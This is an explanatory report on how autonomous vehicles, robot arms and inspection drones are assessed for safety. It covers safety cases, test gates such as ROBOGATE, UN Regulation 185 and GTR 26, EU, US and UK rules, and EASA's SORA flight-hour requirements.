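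Moving a robot or drone to a new place raises a similar problem, even if its software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a weighted amount of the failure-free operation from the old context to that from the new one. For example, two million failure-free drone passes over farmland, at a weight of a quarter, would count as 500,000 in the hills. Reviewers can see this assumption and challenge it, but someone still has to justify choosing a quarter rather than a tenth.

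Staged release limits the harm if these judgements are wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes one approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the assessor calculates a conservative probability that the system will operate for a limited future period without a failure. The operator keeps the first deployment small and expands it as safe operation raises that probability. The first stage still exposes people to risk, so it needs a justification before there is any service record.

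### Writing the argument down

A *safety case* records the argument for release together with its evidence. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For one part of the invented drone's case, it might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In permitted wind, the drone comes within 3 m of the conductor on at most one pass in a million |
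| Argument | The repaired controller copes with gusts up to the limit, and the operator does not fly above it |
| Evidence | Fresh simulated passes, test flights beside a rope, the operator's wind records |
| Counter-evidence | An unexplained simulated breach near a pylon; a wind sensor that reads low in the pylon's shelter |

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which breaks claims into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The diagram also shows assumptions and the context in which a claim holds. Small black squares mark where a separate argument has to show why readers should trust something, such as the completeness of the hazard list.

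Three widely used documents help developers build such a case at different levels. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the evaluation of whole products that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built from claims and supplied long lists of prompts for cars. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the tools, techniques and lifecycle processes for building and evaluating the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that this edition had added trucks. UL's *Intent and key principles* includes lightweight drones in the standard's scope, so the operator of an inspection drone could use it.

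SACE, from the University of York, sets out an eight-stage process with a reusable argument pattern for each stage. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage. For every safety requirement tested, the developer has to argue that the system passed the tests, that the tests were sufficient, that the test platform resembled the real one, and that the people and tools involved were trustworthy. These arguments cover much of premises 2 and 3.

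SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so it cannot be used to decide whether one breach per million passes is acceptable. It also covers only work done before deployment. AMLAS is a similar six-stage process for a single machine-learning component. It was designed for supervised learning completed before release, not for generative models. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) uses version 1.1 of the framework.

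A developer can follow all three documents and still write a bad argument. The documents show where evidence is needed, but a reader has to judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

### A fixed gate instead of an argument

Many software companies release a program only if it passes a fixed set of automatic checks. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes the same for robot arms that pick up and place objects. The system runs in simulation, and an arm passes only if it meets all five thresholds:

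- It grasps successfully in at least 92% of runs.
- Its average time per run is at most 1.1 times the baseline.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of runs.
- It misses the object at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

Kim, of the Seoul company AgentAI, also mapped where arms fail. The first stage used *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads runs evenly by dividing the range of each condition into as many slices as there are runs and using each slice once. A Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper failed 66.7% of 10,000 runs with varying friction, weight, size and other conditions. A UR5e arm with a suction gripper failed 25.7% of its 10,000 runs, though fewer conditions varied. In the second stage, the Franka failed 36.1% of another 10,000 runs in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

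None of these figures is a failure rate in service, because factories do not present objects evenly across the whole range. The runs were used to fit a statistical model of risk. Given one failed run and one successful run at random, the model rates the failed one as riskier 78% of the time, compared with 75% using only the first stage's runs. The 10,000 extra runs improved the model only slightly, and it is still a rough guide at best because it gets more than a fifth of such pairs wrong.

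Kim derives operating limits from the results, including friction above 0.49 and objects lighter than 0.94 kg. These limits are much too loose. At a friction of 0.49, the Franka succeeds half the time, while the gate requires 92%. The limits also don't account for the combined effect of friction and weight. For a 0.9 kg object with a friction of 0.5, which is within both limits, Kim's formula predicts a success rate of only 35%.

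The gate uses a separate set of 68 fixed scenarios. A scripted controller on a Franka arm succeeded in all 68, although scripted control of the same arm failed two-thirds of the runs in the broad sample. The choice of scenarios therefore matters at least as much as the thresholds. Seven learned systems each succeeded in none of the 68. One of them, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T, had succeeded in 97.65% of tests in a different simulator after the same training.

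Kim attributes the collapse to differences between the simulators. A mistake in connecting the learned systems to the new simulator could also have caused it, and the scripted controller's success does not rule that out. Either way, the result is a good reason not to rely on a score from one simulator. Kim has not yet checked the failure boundaries on a real arm.

ROBOGATE also gives each system a "confidence score" out of 100, separate from the five thresholds. The retrained GR00T completed no tasks but scored 49 because it avoided collisions and finished quickly. The published formula limits a system that completes no tasks to 45, so the score seems unreliable as well as misleading.

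Unlike an argued case, a gate takes little effort to run on every version, and its result does not depend on how persuasive anyone is. But a threshold can be less strict than it sounds. An arm that collides in 1% of runs has about an even chance of getting through 68 scenarios without a collision. If its developers may submit a second version that is no better, the chance that at least one will pass rises to about 75%. The same arm would almost never get through 1,000 scenarios without a collision, so a rule of "no collisions" penalises developers for testing more.

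A safety case can deal with such details and with hazards that no fixed set of tests includes, but a skilful writer can use it to explain away a bad result. The case and the gate work best together, with the gate's result as one piece of evidence in the case. Passing the gate should never be enough for release, but failing it should block release until the developers repair the system or change the gate for reasons they would have accepted before seeing the result.

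### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Someone who sets out to show that a drone is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. The criticism is serious because the person writing the safety case usually works for the company that wants to release the product. The team may leave out a failure it considers unrealistic. Developers dismissed the robot-arm fault as implausible a few weeks before it damaged an expensive tool.

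One remedy is independent review. The reviewer should be free to reject the case and should see the raw test records, including searches that the team abandoned, since a reviewer who sees only the finished document will miss whatever it leaves out. Reviewers can also run their own tests. For the drone, a day spent searching for failures with different settings would probably reveal more than the same time spent reading.

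A team can also write down *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. "The wind sensor may read low in the shelter of a pylon" is a defeater for the claim that the drone never flies above its wind limit. The team then has to answer it with evidence or leave it visibly open in the safety case. Writing defeaters makes the team attack its claims instead of supporting them, which should help, but the team can still fill the list with easy objections. It is better if someone outside the team writes some of the defeaters.

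*Safety performance indicators* are measurements used to check the safety case against what happens in service. Each is tied to a claim and has a threshold beyond which the claim becomes doubtful. The best ones track assumptions, because a false assumption usually shows up long before an accident. Suppose the drone's case assumes strong wind on 1% of passes and the true figure is 10%. Over 50 passes on different days, the operator would meet strong wind about five times, which would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. Those passes would have only about a one in three chance of including a breach of the 3 m limit.

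The threshold for an indicator has to be chosen as carefully as the threshold for a gate. ROBOGATE's monitor warns the operator when success over the last 100 runs falls by 5%. An arm with a steady success rate of 92% would trigger that warning by chance in about one in 18 sets of 100 runs, and operators who receive frequent false warnings may start to ignore them. A longer window would reduce false warnings but take longer to reveal a real decline. For a serious hazard, the operator should probably accept the false warnings and decide in advance who has to investigate each one.

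## What road vehicle regulators require

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a new type of car, bus or truck before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in later if it finds a problem. US officials may therefore not see the results of a failure search until after a crash, whereas an approval authority may see them before the vehicle is released.

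### The legal status of the new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The forum produced two documents because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. It leaves each member to bring the rules into its own law.

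Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It would take effect on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

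GTR 26 needed only the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it. A member that decides it cannot do so sends a written notice giving the reason. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety.)

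A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 explains how to apply both sets of rules. It covers critical situations, test environments and the structure of a safety case, among other subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory papers. The forum received the document as an informal paper in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to the site's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The May draft gave explanations and examples but added no new obligations, so a manufacturer could presumably depart from the guidance if it convinces the authority that it still meets the regulation.

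### What manufacturers have to show

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors check these processes. The manufacturer must also write a safety case and support it with virtual, track and real-road tests, and show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. It must record safety data in each vehicle and report on performance after release.

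The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, and they do not set one score that every vehicle must reach. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this emphasis in March 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. The law firm Sidley makes the same point about GTR 26 in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

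Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had interpreted this phrase. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two possible approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. A reference driver is a model of how a good driver would respond, and testers can put it in the same situation as the automated vehicle.

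The choice of reference driver model can decide whether a failure counts against the manufacturer. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 24 m and avoids it. One who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 m and hits it. If a search finds that the automated car also hits the obstacle, the collision is a failure the manufacturer has to repair under the first model but an unavoidable accident under the second. An assessor therefore needs to see the reference driver's settings as well as the results.

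### Whether Regulation 185 requires a failure search

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* is the most detailed public account of Regulation 185's coverage requirements. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in a strict interpretation, but the account quotes the main provisions.

Manufacturers must describe how they identify and generate scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. The scenarios must include nominal, critical and failure situations. A critical situation needs prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe. As in the EU rules, a failure situation involves a fault in the system.

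When choosing which scenarios to run, manufacturers must cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, include cases in which the vehicle must fall back to a safe state, and use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". The parameter space is the set of all values a scenario's conditions can take, such as another car's speed and distance. Manufacturers must also state the method, metrics and targets they used to judge whether they covered the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries reasonably well. The authority then checks whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

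None of these provisions requires a search aimed at failures. A manufacturer could spread its tests evenly across the parameter space, report that it had covered every combination on its list, and still miss a serious problem. Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the automated one, and testers try ten evenly spaced values for each of three quantities: the gap, the difference in speed, and how quickly the other car changes lane, for a total of 1,000 tests. If the automated car crashes only when all three quantities fall within narrow bands, each covering 5% of its range, each band has about a 50% chance of containing a tested value. The 1,000 tests then have only about a one in eight chance of revealing the crash.

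A falsification search could use near misses in the same 1,000 tests to move towards the crash. So there is a good argument that "appropriate techniques" should include a search when a scenario has many parameters or failures are likely to be rare. But an assessor would have to make that argument, and a manufacturer could dispute it.

Foretellix also overstates two points. It calls Regulation 185 the first regulation to require proof of ODD coverage, but the EU's 2022 rules already required authorities to check for reasonable coverage. It also says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The provisions it quotes make mileage insufficient by itself, but road testing is one of the three required kinds of test, and driving on ordinary roads can reveal conditions that nobody put into a scenario.

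### Tests run by the authority

Authorities can use *confirmatory testing* to check the claims in the safety case, rather than relying entirely on the manufacturer's results. An explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system's design, its ODD and the claims. The tests could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could be virtual if the simulator was suitable.

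This lets an assessor run a small failure search, which would be a much better use of the time than repeating tests the vehicle has already passed. Passing 50 randomly chosen tests would show with 95% confidence only that the vehicle fails in no more than about 6% of the conditions they were drawn from, far too weak a result to confirm a claim about rare crashes. Fifty tests close to the manufacturer's worst results could reveal whether a repair was too narrow or whether the simulator made the vehicle look safer than it is. The assessor can choose such tests only if the manufacturer discloses those results.

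### Minimum scenarios in the European Union

The EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles combines set scenarios with a safety argument. It covers automated valet parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route between two points. In critical scenarios, the vehicle must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision.

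The European Commission defines critical scenarios as including unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, but requires vehicles to handle only those that are "reasonably foreseeable". This leaves it unclear whether vehicles must handle many of the scenarios that a failure search finds. A manufacturer could argue that a strange combination of rain, glare and a swerving van was not foreseeable, but that argument is much weaker if its own search has already found the combination. Finding the problem improves safety if the manufacturer fixes it, but a cautious legal department could also see a reason to limit the search. Authorities could counter this by treating a weak search as a defect in the safety case.

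Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under the scheme. The European Commission has begun to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, and added a list of tests for that use. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h. In one test, the smallest road user that the system can detect, or a dummy of that size, has to be placed in up to eight positions on the car's path. Here are three of them:

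| Position of the object | Set location |
|---|---|
| On the path to the parking space | At least one vehicle length from the space |
| At the top of a downward ramp | 0 to 1 m after the slope becomes constant |
| On the flat area below the ramp | 0 to 1 m after the ground becomes flat |

The car has to stop before reaching an object and continue once somebody removes it. Manufacturers choose the tests relevant to their operational design domain, while the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios or conditions. This arrangement is harder to manipulate than a fixed list of tests with published pass marks, but two authorities could set different criteria.

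Under the parking rules, a parking system must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in its direction of travel. Suppose a child steps out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. From 30 km/h it needs about 7.5 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the collision. To stop in time, it would have to pass the pillar at about 18 km/h or less. If a search finds this collision, engineers can't dismiss it as unavoidable, because the rule requires the car to drive more slowly near pillars. Such a strict rule is realistic in a car park, but it could bring traffic on an ordinary street close to a halt.

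The scenarios regulators set are only a minimum, and manufacturers still have to generate others. The French study *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* found existing lists insufficient, partly because the EU scenarios mainly involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. It adds vehicles that hide other road users or block a manoeuvre. A car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian in plain view might still hit one who steps out from behind a parked van. The French transport directorate DGITM also stresses scenario generation in *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), which aims to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations.

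EU manufacturers must also submit an information document to the authority. It covers how they selected scenarios, the methods and tools they used, and the results, with their uncertainty and the manufacturer's interpretation. An assessor can reasonably use the entry on uncertainty to ask how likely a search was to miss a failure, though the template does not explicitly require this information.

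### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These standards were largely written for vehicles with human drivers, so they contain detailed requirements for brakes and controls but no general test of how well an automated system drives.

NHTSA is revising the older standards. In March 2026 it published *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), and in June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. These changes remove obstacles to unusual designs but do not require evidence that the software can handle a pedestrian or a construction zone.

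A separate plan would address driving behaviour. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described it in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and tests to measure them. Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". NHTSA plans to seek public comments first and hopes to finish before President Trump's current term ends.

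This preference for fixed tests suits self-certification, because a company that certifies its own product needs to know what counts as passing. It would also be odd to ask the company to judge its own safety argument sceptically. But a search for failures has no natural pass mark, because a better search finds more failures. NHTSA could fix the search program, the number of runs and the permitted result, but manufacturers would then tune their vehicles to that program.

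NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public comment docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to close it on 31 July 2027, though it may extend the period. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases and "verification and validation with advanced testing methodologies". The second would be an obvious place to explain what a good failure search involves. The agency intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter.

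Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. This would bring US practice closer to the UN approach, but its value would depend on whether NHTSA received the evidence behind the case and had enough specialists to examine it. A manufacturer could write a safety case without showing anyone its full list of failures.

### Britain's safety principles

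In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Ministers must write the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that the use of these vehicles makes British roads safer overall.

Being as safe as a careful driver is a harder standard to meet than being as safe as the average driver. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk, tired and reckless drivers cover 10% of the distance and cause 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then covers 90% of the distance and causes 60% of the crashes, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A vehicle that matched the average would crash 1.5 times as often as a careful driver over the same distance.

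The EU definition of unreasonable risk compares an automated vehicle with a manually driven one in similar conditions, which seems closer to an average-driver standard than to a competent and careful one. However, manufacturers must also take account of data on competent and careful driving when they set their acceptance criteria, so the two standards may differ less in practice.

The British principles describe the result a vehicle should achieve, but they do not specify how much simulation a developer needs or what an authority should do about a failure that happens once in a million journeys. An assessor still has to judge the failures found in testing against the principles. For example, a careful driver would slow down in fog, so a failure that occurs only at full speed in fog would count heavily against the vehicle even if fog is rare.

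### Fixed tests or argued cases

The main dispute over these rules is whether authorities should rely on fixed tests with pass marks or on a manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe. Fixed tests let an authority compare two vehicles directly and let a small company find out in advance what it has to do. Like the robot-arm gate, they also leave less room for persuasion.

However, engineers can tune a vehicle to a published test. If every valet-parking system is tested with an object within the first metre of a ramp, developers will make sure theirs can detect it, and may pay less attention to an object 3 m down the slope. Authorities can reduce this problem by publishing the type of test but keeping the exact values secret until the day of the test. Results would then be less comparable between vehicles, unless every vehicle faced values of similar difficulty.

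A manufacturer can adapt a safety case to a vehicle that no test designer anticipated. Japan gives the example of *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper credits these systems with flexible responses and less need for detailed maps. It also raises concerns that the model's decisions are hard to inspect, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

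Black-box failure searches avoid the first concern, and testers can handle the second by repeating runs. Finding the cause of a failure is harder. In a conventional system, engineers might trace a crash to a detector that missed a cyclist, then test a new detector separately. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector to replace, so they would have to retrain the whole model and repeat the full search for failures.

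Japan proposes to identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider changing the rules. This order is sensible, but manufacturers may apply for approval before the discussion is finished. In the meantime, an authority can assess these systems using the safety-case approach, provided it has staff who understand end-to-end models.

That dependence on the assessor's skill is the strongest objection to argued cases, and the treaty behind Regulation 185 makes it more serious. Members recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved by one authority can be used in other member countries even if their authorities would have noticed a gap in its case. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competencies of approval authorities applied to those receiving an approval from abroad. The British representative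 answered that it applied only to those granting one.

Britain also submitted a list of technical and drafting problems in the regulation for a meeting in October 2026, and a comparison of the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comparison shows some requirements with no specific assessment, some assessments with no corresponding requirement, and differences in wording between the two. One authority may carefully check a requirement that has no specific assessment, while another may not check it at all. A manufacturer assessed on something the regulation doesn't require can object that it never had to produce the evidence.

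Section 8, the assessment section, matters for failure searches because it contains three of the coverage provisions that Foretellix quotes, including the check that all the tests together cover enough. Britain asked whether to keep the section, align it with the requirements, simplify it, move its content or remove it. If it were removed without replacement, manufacturers would still have to explain their coverage targets, but the instructions to assessors would be weaker.

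Some governments want more detail than the UN rules provide. China's representative welcomed the draft GTR but described national rules with additional and more specific provisions. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI, so that each product would not need special AI tests and each model update would not need a new approval. But the earlier examples of retraining show that a sound process can still produce a bad update, so an audit would not remove the need to search the new version for failures.

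Fixed tests seem the better foundation for a narrow, slow task such as parking, because designers can list most of the important situations. A robotaxi in a large city meets far more variety, and a safety case is probably the only practical way to bring the evidence together. An authority can still compare robotaxis to some extent by giving them all a common set of tests with undisclosed values, then using confirmatory testing to challenge the claims specific to each one. This requires skilled assessors, and better wording in the rules cannot make up for a shortage of them.

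### What an assessor should ask about a failure search

An assessor needs enough information to tell a thorough search for failures from a superficial one. The table lists five questions alongside the scenario, coverage and risk-management provisions of Regulation 185 and the EU's performance and documentation requirements.

| Question for the manufacturer | UN Regulation 185 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
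| How large was the search budget? | Not specified | Not specified |
| What disturbances could the search use? | Largely required, through the description of scenario generation and selection | Largely required, through the description of scenarios, methods and tools |
| Why did the search stop? | Partly required, through coverage targets | Partly required, through validation targets |
| What is the full list of findings? | Not specified | Partly required, through a description of the results and their uncertainty |
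| What did engineers do about each finding? | Partly required, through risk-management processes | Partly required, through safety-management processes |

The *budget* should include the number of runs, the computing time and any searches the team abandoned. If the developers of the example inspection drone report no breach of the 3 m limit in 10,000 passes, the assessor should ask whether those passes came from one search or the best of five, and how many planted faults a search with the same budget would find.

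The *disturbance model* consists of the conditions that the search could vary, their limits and, where relevant, their probabilities. The current rules come closest to requiring this information, since manufacturers must explain how they generate scenarios. An assessor may still need to ask for the exact limits and the records that support them, because a description such as "realistic wind" is too vague.

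A *stopping rule* states in advance when the search will end. "After 10,000 passes" and "when we have covered every pair of conditions" are both clear rules. "When we stopped finding failures" is much weaker, since searches can get stuck. A coverage target under Regulation 185 can serve as a stopping rule, but meeting it shows only that the tests reached the listed conditions. If the team changed the rule during testing, it should explain why.

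The *full list of findings* should contain every distinct failure, including false alarms, accidents the team considered unavoidable, and failures outside the ODD. With only a summary such as "all critical issues resolved", the assessor can't check which issues the team called critical. The list may be hard to obtain if one company supplies the driving software and another builds the vehicle. A British paper from October 2026 considers approving driving systems separately from vehicles, which could avoid repeated assessments. It also warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. An authority that approved the two separately would need access to both companies' lists.

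The record should show what engineers did about each finding, even if they dismissed it, and who made the decision. It should also include the software version and the later tests that support the decision. Suppose the drone team found 40 breaches, repaired 31, excluded six by lowering the wind limit and dismissed three as unrealistic. The assessor could begin confirmatory testing with the three dismissed cases, because nobody has changed the drone to handle them, and then test variations of the 31 repaired cases.

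## What drone regulators and infrastructure operators require

Drone approval usually depends on the planned flight, whereas approval of an ordinary car covers almost any road. Regulators consider where the drone will go, how many people live underneath, and which other aircraft use the airspace. The same drone may need little evidence to fly over a fenced field but a full aircraft certificate to fly over a town.

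The usual method in Europe is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It covers the "specific" category of flights, which are too risky for the rules on hobby drones but do not automatically need to be regulated like airliners. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, released the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it for EU operators in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

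### From the flight to an assurance level

SORA's two main targets are fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours and, in uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours.

The operator first works out a *ground risk class* from the drone's size, its top speed and the population below. The example inspection drone measures 1.5 m between its farthest blade tips and can reach 20 m/s. The table shows its class before any safety measures and the resulting *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The table assumes the drone will seldom meet other aircraft.

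| People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None except those involved in the flight | 1 | II |
| Under 5 | 3 | II |
| Under 50 | 4 | III |
| Under 500 | 5 | IV |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI |

If the line crosses small farms with fewer than 50 people per km², the drone is in class 4 and the operation is SAIL III. But the operator has to base the classification on the most crowded part of the route and its safety margin. One hamlet of houses on large plots could raise the whole operation to SAIL IV, so it may be worth inspecting that stretch some other way.

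Safety measures can lower the class. If the crew can watch the ground and steer the drone away from people, its class drops to 3 and the operation's SAIL drops to II. A drone no more than 1 m across would also start one class lower. These changes protect people but don't make the drone less likely to hit the wire.

The *air risk class* runs from a, where other aircraft are hardly ever present, to d, where they are common. A flight close to an obstacle can qualify for class a if crewed aircraft generally do not fly there and the authority agrees. Power companies also inspect lines by helicopter, so the operator should check for such flights before assuming class a. For the drone over farmland, classes a and b both give SAIL III, while class c gives SAIL IV.

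Class b also requires some means of avoiding other aircraft. EASA expects drones below 500 feet to do this mostly by descending rapidly. A rapid descent beside a power line could itself cause a collision, so testers should include this manoeuvre in the failure search.

### What each level demands

The SAIL limits how often the operator may lose control to $10^{-\text{SAIL}}$ times per flight hour, or once in 1,000 hours at SAIL III. The target of one death per million hours is then met at SAIL III if no more than one loss of control in 1,000 kills somebody. This is plausible over farmland. If a falling drone endangers 20 m² and 50 people per km² are spread evenly outdoors, about one crash in 1,000 would endanger someone.

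SORA lists 17 safety objectives, and the SAIL determines how strictly each applies. At low assurance, the applicant declares that it has met the objective. At medium assurance, the applicant normally also supplies evidence, but may not have to if it follows a method EASA has published. At high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim.

At SAIL III, one objective, on operating procedures, needs high robustness, nine need medium, six need low and one does not apply. The objective on system safety and reliability, which would cover much of the drone's software, needs only low robustness. At SAIL II, the operator does not have to show the authority that it complies with that objective or the one on adverse weather. However, if a feature is novel or complex and the designer has little experience with it, the designer has to explain in writing how the design limits hazards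 from likely failures. This requirement would seem to apply to a learned system that locates power lines.

EASA checks the drone's design from SAIL IV upward, issuing a *design verification report* at SAIL IV and a type certificate at SAIL V and VI. Under its *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), each applicant for a type certificate must define the airspace, surrounding areas and operating restrictions, and the certificate permits operations only under those conditions.

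EASA's strictest proposed limit was a probability of $10^{-8}$ for catastrophic failure conditions at SAIL VI. Several commenters called EASA's limits arbitrary and more conservative than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the limits follow from SORA's safety targets. Test flights could not show whether a drone meets the $10^{-8}$ figure. If it is a rate per hour, the zero-event calculation would require about 300 million flight hours without such a failure, so the evidence has to come mainly from analysis of the design.

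### Approval by flight hours

For lower levels, EASA allows a manufacturer to show reliability by flying. *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) applies the zero-event calculation used earlier for road testing, with loss of control as the event. The 2025 guidance gives the flight hours required for each level.

| SAIL | Limit on loss of control | Hours by the calculation | Hours in EASA's guidance |
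|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | 30 |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 300 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | Not considered feasible |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | Not considered feasible |
| VI | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | Not considered feasible |

The hours therefore support the claim at 95% confidence if the drone never loses control and the test flights resemble the real ones. This is a rare case in which the amount of testing a regulator requires matches the reliability it wants to show.

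National authorities and companies objected to the 3,000 hours, according to EASA's replies to comments. Poland's authority calculated that completing that many hours would take 375 days at eight hours a day. Italy's authority thought the method might be no easier than a conventional design review. A Finnish drone company complained that the authority's charges could rise a hundredfold from SAIL II to SAIL III.

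The burden is smaller than the Polish figure suggests, because the flight hours can be split among several drones. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would finish in 38 days. EASA also lets manufacturers count suitable flights from lower-risk operations and replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests that give at least as much confidence. However, flying ten drones for 300 hours each would not expose a motor that wears out after 500. EASA therefore limits the life of parts that wear to what the longest-flying test drone has demonstrated.

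A reliable drone can also fail the test by bad luck. A drone that loses control on average once in 10,000 hours, a tenth of the SAIL III limit, still has a 26% chance of losing control at least once in 3,000 hours. A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to search for failures in simulation first, even if the authority gives no credit for the search.

The drone maker Wingtra asked what would happen if a failure occurred after 2,000 successful hours. Under EASA's method, the manufacturer must find the root cause and agree any changes with the agency. If a design change might invalidate the earlier hours, extra tests must show that those hours still count before the programme resumes. In extreme cases, the extra testing amounts to starting again.

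Repairing the drone and continuing the test is sensible engineering, but it weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose the repaired drone passes its extra tests and flies the remaining 1,000 hours safely. On their own, those hours support only a claim that the drone loses control no more than three times per 1,000 hours, which is three times the limit. Counting the first 2,000 hours too assumes that the repair removed the fault completely and introduced no others. If the manufacturer left the design alone and counted the failure, it would need about 4,700 hours in total.

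Operators can also use their flight record to qualify for higher-risk operations. In an example from EASA, an operator with SAIL II permission to fly over up to 500 people per km² completes 3,000 hours without losing control. It may then fly at SAIL III over up to 5,000 people per km², with everything else unchanged. This form of staged release produces evidence from real operations rather than test flights.

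The test hours are weak evidence that the inspection drone will meet its most important requirement, staying at least 3 m from the wire. EASA defines loss of control as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that no contingency procedure can handle. A drone that drifts to 2.6 m from the wire and recovers may not meet that definition. Even if the testers recorded every breach of the 3 m limit, 3,000 hours would amount to 180,000 one-minute passes. If none of those passes breached the limit, the results would support an upper bound of one breach in 60,000 passes, but the operator will tolerate only one in a million.

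### Declarations and fixed tests

Instead of using the flight-hours method, manufacturers at SAIL III can declare that a drone complies with the separate methods EASA has published for objectives such as maintenance, system safety, radio links and adverse weather. According to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS operated in SAIL* (2024), EASA also encourages applicants to run a set of controllability tests from a European drone standard.

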